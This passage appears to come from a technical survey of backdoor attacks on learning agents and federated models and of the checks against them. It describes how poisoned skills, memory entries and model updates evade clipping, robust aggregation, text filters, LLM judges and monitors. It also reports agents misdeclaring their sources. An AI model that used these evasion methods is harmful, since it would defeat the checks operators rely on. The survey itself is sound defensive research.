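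These backdoors persisted, whereas some in federated learning fade. After up to five further updates from clean tasks, the attack success rate in SkillOpt was still between 42% and 47%. A written rule can stay in a skill until the system edits or deletes it. Luo and colleagues list SkillClaw among the systems exposed to this threat but did not test it. Its nightly comparison might stop some attacks, particularly if the poisoned revision performed worse on ordinary tasks.

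Performance tests may also favour the less visible kind of backdoor. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* that it is easier to make an agent do something extra while answering correctly than to make it answer wrongly, because the revision process favours whatever solves tasks.

#### When the skill outlasts the records

Reviewing the task records that a skill is learned from may be more informative than reviewing the skill itself. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) placed poisoned task records where two systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill, would learn from them. A language model judged 98.5% of the poisoned records malicious, but only 11.4% of the skills that SkillX extracted from them. When Anything2Skill read the records as documents, the rate fell from 100% for the records to 44.4% for the skills.

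The fall in SkillX probably overstates how well the extraction hid harmful content. The 65 poisoned records produced 264 skills, about four per record, and some of those skills may have contained only the harmless parts of a record. A judge would be right to pass them. Still, an operator who checks only the finished skills has much less evidence than one who also checks the records.

Deleting the records afterwards did not reliably undo the damage. Ying and colleagues gave an agent 25 tasks related to the attacks. With the extracted skills in place, 10 of the tasks led to a skill that broke the experiment's safety rules. After the researchers deleted the original records, 8 did, which the paper reports as 80% persistence. Because that figure is based on only ten tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Some persistence is to be expected, though, because SkillX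 stores its skills separately from the records. To clean up properly, an operator has to know which skills came from which records.

*SkillJack* did not run a performance test, so it does not show that these skills would pass one. Its success rates mostly measure whether the agent selected a skill that a pattern detector or a language model classified as harmful, without carrying out the action on a real service. The skills were also less selective than a typical backdoor. In a library where 305 of 356 skills were poisoned, the agent also selected a harmful skill in 3 of 15 ordinary tasks. A test that recorded the agent's actions would have a fair chance of detecting behaviour that common.

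### Laboratory results and the field

Malicious skills have appeared in public marketplaces, but many of them need no trigger. A skill that steals passwords every time it runs is not a trigger-conditional backdoor, and a test that monitored its actions on any ordinary task could catch it. A marketplace may also list a skill that no one has run on trusted tasks to compare the results.

None of the attack studies in this section documents a skill found in real use that had a trigger-conditional backdoor and had passed a performance test. Feng and colleagues took their templates from a real marketplace but added the backdoors themselves, and the other researchers also created the attacks they tested. The closest demonstrations are the laboratory attacks on SkillOpt, in which backdoored skills passed a working validation step.

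The lack of field cases is only weak evidence that such skills are not in use, because users have little reason to report a skill that does its job well and misbehaves only under a rare condition. On the other hand, an attacker who can already get people to install a skill that steals passwords on every run may see no need for anything more elaborate.

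## Checks that look beyond task accuracy

A backdoor that leaves task scores unchanged may still leave other signs, for example in the size of an update, the wording of a memory entry or the action an agent is about to take. Some of the checks below look for these signs. Others limit how much harm one contribution can do, without detecting backdoors.

### Limits on the size of an update

The size limit that stops model replacement is called clipping. It shrinks every update longer than a bound $M$ and keeps its direction. In the form that Sun and colleagues use, an update $\Delta$ becomes

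$$\Delta_{\text{clipped}} = \frac{\Delta}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta\rVert / M)}$$

where the length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared parameter changes.

Suppose a model has two parameters and 30 participants take part in a round. The attacker's backdoored model differs from the shared one by (1.2, 1.6), a distance of 2. To replace the shared model, the attacker multiplies this difference by 30 and submits (36, 48), which has length 60. If the maximum length is $M = 3$, the server divides the update by 20, which leaves (1.8, 2.4). Averaging over 30 participants then moves the shared model by (0.06, 0.08), only 5% of the way to the backdoored one. The server doesn't change an honest update of length 1.5 because it is below the maximum.

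In Sun and colleagues' handwriting experiment, about 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. With one attacker among the 30 participants in every round, limiting update length to 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. Adding a little random noise to the parameters made the looser limit work better. This technique comes from differential privacy, which uses noise to hide any one person's contribution, but the defence needs much less noise than privacy usually does.

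Bagdasaryan and colleagues, however, had found that clipping and noise strong enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced accuracy in their word-prediction task. Their attackers made up 5% of the 1,000 participants in a round, compared with 3.3% in the handwriting experiment, and the tasks were very different, so the loss of accuracy probably depends on the application.

In a paper written partly as a reply to Sun and colleagues, Wang and colleagues showed that edge-case backdoors can survive clipping, because an attacker who returns often enough can build one up without an oversized update. They also found that noise lowered accuracy on photographs of Southwest aircraft more than on ordinary photographs.

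In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) largely reconcile the two positions. They compared backdoors on common inputs, such as ordinary sevens, and rare ones, such as European-style sevens. Clipping stopped every attack that lasted a single round. When one attacker took part in every round, backdoors on common inputs stayed below a 10% success rate, but those on rare inputs reached 50% after 75 rounds on handwriting and 500 on CIFAR-10. They think an attacker is unlikely to persist like this in a very large system, where it would need to control more than 1% of the devices. In a consortium of a few dozen hospitals, one dishonest member would be enough to exceed that share.

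Honest updates get shorter as training converges, so a bound that suits the early rounds later lets an attacker send overly long updates. Lycklama and colleagues therefore set the bound at 1.5 times the median update length in the current round. On handwriting data, the resulting bound ranged from 0.24 to 0.86. A bound of 0.1 slowed training because honest participants had to shrink their updates a lot.

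Secure aggregation normally prevents the server from measuring the length of each update. RoFL has each participant prove cryptographically that its masked update is within the clipping bound, without revealing the update. This takes extra computation, but it makes clipping one of the few checks in this field that work when individual updates are hidden.

### Agreement among participants

A server can also replace the average with a rule that favours whatever most participants agree on. The median rule takes the middle value of each parameter's changes, so one extreme update has little effect, but it also discards knowledge that only a minority holds. If only 3 of 100 participants use a certain word, the other 97 leave that word's parameters unchanged. The median change is therefore zero, and the model learns nothing about the word however many rounds it trains.

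This probably explains part of the accuracy loss that Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured. Without any attack, their word predictor reached 19.3% accuracy with averaging but only 16.2% with the median, a loss of about one correct prediction in six.

Krum instead selects the single submission with the lowest total distance to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of submissions and $f$ is the number that might be malicious. If five participants want to change one parameter by 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 4.0, and $f = 1$, the server compares each value with its two nearest neighbours and selects 1.1. The shared model then becomes one participant's model, which may reveal some of that person's data.

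Dao and colleagues tested these rules on CIFAR-10. The table shows attack success rates when all compromised participants attacked together in one round, and when they attacked whenever the server selected them.

| Rule | One round, fixed pattern | Repeated, fixed pattern | Repeated, edge case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4% | 58.2% | 46.6% |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% | 46.8% |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% | 50.7% |
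| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% | 32.5% |

The median did not protect against the repeated attacks. Krum worked well against the repeated fixed pattern but poorly against the single-round attack, where the malicious updates were close together and so looked like a consensus. On the FEMNIST handwriting data, the edge-case backdoor succeeded 96.5% of the time under Krum, slightly more often than under plain averaging. In a separate comparison without an attack, accuracy was 74.8% with averaging, 73.3% with clipping, 68.2% with Krum and 54.1% with the median.

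#### Rare knowledge and rare backdoors

Krum also excludes submissions from honest participants. Wang and colleagues divided photographs of Southwest aircraft between an attacker and ten honest participants, whose photographs were correctly labeled. Krum never selected a submission from any of the eleven. A variant that averages several submissions occasionally accepted the honest participants' submissions, but only when more than one of the ten took part in the same round.

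In another experiment, one of 90 participants had 588 correctly labelled photographs of aircraft from the airline WOW. Krum kept out the attacker's Southwest backdoor, but it also rejected this participant, and the shared model did poorly on WOW aircraft. Without Krum, the model learned to recognise WOW aircraft but also acquired the backdoor.

The linear model from the section on edge cases shows why honest and malicious updates are hard to separate. An honest participant with Southwest photographs might raise the weight on the airline's colours by 0.5, while an attacker lowers it by 0.5 and everyone else leaves it at zero. The two updates are equally long and equally far from the majority, so a rule based only on size or distance must treat them alike. Telling them apart requires knowing the correct label for a Southwest aircraft.

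#### A recent defence

Newer methods are designed to reject fewer honest participants. Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) based *FedSurrogate* on the observation that a backdoor tends to affect a few of a model's layers more than the rest. In each round, the server finds the layers where the participants' updates differ most in direction. It groups participants by their updates to those layers and provisionally trusts the largest group. A second test uses evidence accumulated over many rounds to remove remaining suspects from that group and readmit participants whose updates seem to have been unusual for innocent reasons.

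The server replaces the suspicious layers of each update it still considers malicious with those of a similar trusted participant, then gives the result less weight instead of discarding it. This keeps some of what the participant's data contributed to the other layers, which matters if the server flagged the participant by mistake.

In the main tests, 4 of 20 participants were malicious, and the data were unevenly distributed among them all. Across four image datasets and three kinds of attack, the attack success rate stayed below 2.1%, and the server wrongly flagged 1% to 9% of honest participants. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.7%, compared with 90.1% under plain averaging. FLAME, an older defence that combines grouping, clipping and noise, stopped the backdoors about as well but excluded 32% of honest participants and reduced accuracy to 83.3%.

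FedSurrogate depends on an honest majority. Attack success stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% of participants malicious, but rose to 15% at 40% and 75% at 45%. The server must also see every update. Abacha and colleagues mainly used small patches as triggers. They did not test honest participants who held rare examples like the WOW photographs, so the results do not show that the method avoids Krum's dilemma.

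Results for such defences also vary widely between laboratories. FLAME held the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.8% in Abacha and colleagues' tests, but Dao and colleagues measured 84% for a fixed pattern, with FLAME catching only 11.5% of malicious updates. FLShield, which had nearly eliminated several backdoors in its own evaluation, let through an average of 76% in the FedSurrogate comparison. FLAME's results probably differ partly because Abacha and colleagues had all 20 participants train in every round, whereas Dao and colleagues selected 10 of 100 at random. An operator would need to test a defence with the same number of participants and kind of data as the real system.

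### Filters and judges that read text

Requests, memories and skills consist largely of text, which a defender can read. A simple filter measures perplexity, or how unlikely a language model finds a text. For a text of $T$ words or word fragments $w_1, \dots, w_T$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

If the model gives every word a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Strings of random characters score far higher, so a filter can block requests above a threshold. Another defence has a language model rephrase each request before the agent acts on it, to try to break any trigger that depends on exact wording.

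Neither defence did much against AgentPoison, the attack on retrieval stores. The table gives the share of triggered requests that led to the final harmful effect. The first column covers the four combinations of model and retriever in the main experiments.

| Agent | No defence | Perplexity filter | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 55–60% | 47% | 50% |
| Question answering | 59–73% | 61% | 62% |

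For question answering, where ordinary mistakes inflate the rates, neither defence clearly reduced the backdoor's effect. The perplexity filter was useful against a cruder attack with unnatural-looking triggers, reducing its success rate on the driving agent from about 40% to 4.6%. Such a filter catches odd text, so it can miss a trigger or planted memory written in ordinary prose. It may also block legitimate requests that contain product codes or unusual names.

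A language model that judges the meaning of an entry might do better, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Such judges barely helped in *MemForm*, and in *SkillJack* they flagged few of the skills that one system extracted from malicious records. Judges have also done poorly at the simpler job of keeping false claims out of a memory that several agents share.

### Rules based on where a claim came from

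*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of deciding what enters a memory shared by agents. In each test, six agents read their own sources and the shared memory for six rounds and proposed claims to add. An admission rule accepted each claim or kept it out. Another agent then answered a question using only the shared memory. The researchers ran 100 scenarios with each of four language models.

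Their source-type rule admits a claim if it has recent support from an authoritative type of source, such as an official register, and nothing contradicts it. A majority vote admits a claim that more sources support than contradict, though in these tests a single uncontradicted source was enough. A stricter vote requires two sources that do not seem to be copies of each other. The table gives the range across the four models.

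| Admission rule | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% |
| Language-model judge | 33–100% | 32–100% |
| Two separate sources | 12–31% | 5–13% |
| Source-type rule | 12–16% | 13–48% |

The judges barely distinguished true claims from false ones. Two of them admitted almost everything. The other two, which used Llama 3.1 and Claude Opus 5, rejected many claims but admitted true and false ones at nearly the same rate. Requiring two separate sources kept out most false claims and an even larger share of true ones. Li and colleagues also tried A-MemGuard's consistency check. It rejected at most 18% of false claims with any model, because the false claims usually came with a supporting source.

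Li and colleagues tested a confidence-based rule only on a separate set of 400 fixed cases, without running agents, so its results are not directly comparable.

With the source-type rule, the final agent repeated a false claim in 6% to 9% of tests and answered correctly in 58% to 65% of the tests that had a right answer. Under most of the other rules that still let the agent answer, it gave false answers in 22% to 47% of tests. With Claude Opus 5 as the judge, the false-answer rate was closer, at 19%, but the agent answered correctly only 40% of the time.

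It matters which claims are admitted to memory because agents rarely check what is already there. When the memory held one false claim and nothing to contradict it, the final agent repeated the claim in at least 97% of tests. When the memory also held a true claim, the agent gave only the false answer in 15% of tests and mentioned both answers in another 29%.

The source-type rule's weakness is that it depends on the label being correct. The final agent never repeated a false claim when a reworded copy of it was labeled as ordinary web text, but did so 70% of the time when the same kind of copy was labeled as a register document. The system should therefore assign the label itself, based on where it fetched the text, rather than accept one from the contributor. A correctly labeled source can still be wrong, and the rule was useless in scenarios where no authoritative source existed.

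These were false claims, not backdoors, but the result is still relevant because a rule based on origin works the same way whether or not a trigger appears in testing. Such a rule would be harder to apply to learned skills, whose authority comes from many users' experience rather than from an official document.

#### Finding everything that came from a bad record

A record of origins is also useful after a backdoor has entered. *SkillJack* showed that extracted skills can persist, so deleting the original entry may not be enough. Suppose an agent reads a bad entry and writes two new ones, and other agents read those and write five more. The operator has to find all eight entries, which is possible only if the system recorded what each agent read before writing.

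Agents' declarations of their sources are unreliable. In Li and colleagues' 60 basic scenarios, agents run by Claude Opus 5 declared using the shared memory for 189 of about 500 proposed claims, or 38%. But when the researchers stopped the agents from reading that memory, the number of proposed claims fell by about three quarters, which suggests that the memory had influenced many more. Agents run by Qwen never declared a source from the shared memory. Li and colleagues mention MemTX, a system that can undo a bad entry and what followed from it, but it also relies on what the writer declares.

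An automatic log of everything each agent fetched would avoid that problem, but it would also link many unaffected entries to the bad one, because an agent may read an entry without using it. The operator could quarantine all the linked entries and restore those that another source still supports. This takes storage and review time, and some sound knowledge will be unavailable in the meantime.

In federated learning, subtracting a malicious update does not reliably remove its effects, because honest participants have since trained the model it changed. It is safer to restore a copy of the model from before the attack and repeat the later rounds, if the operator kept one and can tell when the attack happened.

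### Searching a model for triggers

If the backdoor is in a language model's weights, an operator can search for its trigger before deployment with a tool such as the Microsoft scanner described earlier. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner ranks possible triggers by their effect on the model's outputs and on its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one. The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence of how well the scanner works on the largest models. The scanner also does not inspect external memory.

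The search method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, which finds a trigger's topic rather than the trigger itself, also gave a useful lead on a second public model. That model's safety training fails when a request appears between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method produced prompts about playing an archaic character. The method would help an investigator much less if the trigger had no recognisable theme.

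A defender can also monitor a model's internal activity while it works. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple classifiers that detected when a model with a deliberately planted backdoor was about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning they scored a randomly chosen triggered case higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Such classifiers could still raise many false alarms when the trigger is rare. If 1 task in 10,000 carries the trigger and a classifier flags 1% of ordinary tasks, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one.

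The same paper reports that training a model to behave well despite deliberate disturbances to its internal activity made it easier to remove backdoors whose triggers the defender did not know. Ordinary safety training had not reliably removed such backdoors.

### Limits on what an agent may do

An operator can restrict an agent's actions without knowing whether it has a backdoor. If a hospital agent has permission to read records but not delete them, a poisoned memory can make it attempt a deletion, but the database will reject the attempt. The limit works on the first triggered task, even if the trigger is too rare to appear in a validation sample. It has to be set outside the agent, in the database or the payment system, where nothing the agent reads can change it.

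Monitoring is a weaker version of the same idea. The system compares each tool call with what the user's task requires, and stops or reports any that do not fit. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites a study in which such monitoring could catch an agent backdoor triggered by the date, which standard tests of the model's behaviour had missed. One laboratory case is weak evidence of how often monitoring would work in practice, or how many false alarms it would raise.

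Permissions help least when the harmful action is also a normal part of the job. A driving agent must be able to stop suddenly, so the operator cannot forbid it. An agent that pays bills needs access to money, but the operator can limit the amount, restrict payments to known accounts or require a person to approve new ones. If the agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and 2% involve a payment to a new account, someone has to review 20 payments a day. That is manageable, but reviewers who rarely find a problem for months may stop looking carefully. Permissions also do not protect against a wrong answer, such as a misread photograph, unless another system checks the answer before anyone acts on it.

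The table compares the checks in this section.

| Check | What it inspects | What it can catch or prevent | Main costs and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Length of each update | Model replacement | Little accuracy if the bound is right; repeated edge-case attacks can get through |
| Added noise | Nothing; it blurs the model | Some backdoors that survive clipping | Accuracy, especially on rare inputs |
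| Median | Middle value of each parameter's changes | Some oversized updates | A large loss of accuracy, even without an attack |
| Krum | Distances between updates | Some repeated backdoors | Honest participants with rare data; one person's privacy |
| FedSurrogate | Direction of updates in selected layers | Patch backdoors, with up to about 35% of participants malicious | Up to about 3 points of accuracy in the main tests; the server must see every update |
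| Perplexity filter, rephrasing | Wording of requests | Unnatural-looking triggers | Extra processing; fluent triggers mostly get through |
| Language-model judge | Meaning of records, memories and skills | Openly malicious text | Rejects true claims about as often as false ones |
| Source-type rule | Origin of a claim | False claims from weak sources | More than half of true claims; fails if the label is wrong |
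| Log of what agents read | Links between entries | Copies of an entry already known to be bad | Storage, review time and some sound entries |
| Trigger search | Weights and outputs of a model | Mainly fixed triggers the model has memorised | Access to the model; does not cover external memory |
| Permissions and monitoring | Actions an agent attempts | Actions the task does not need | Human approvals and blocked work; cannot stop harm through permitted actions |
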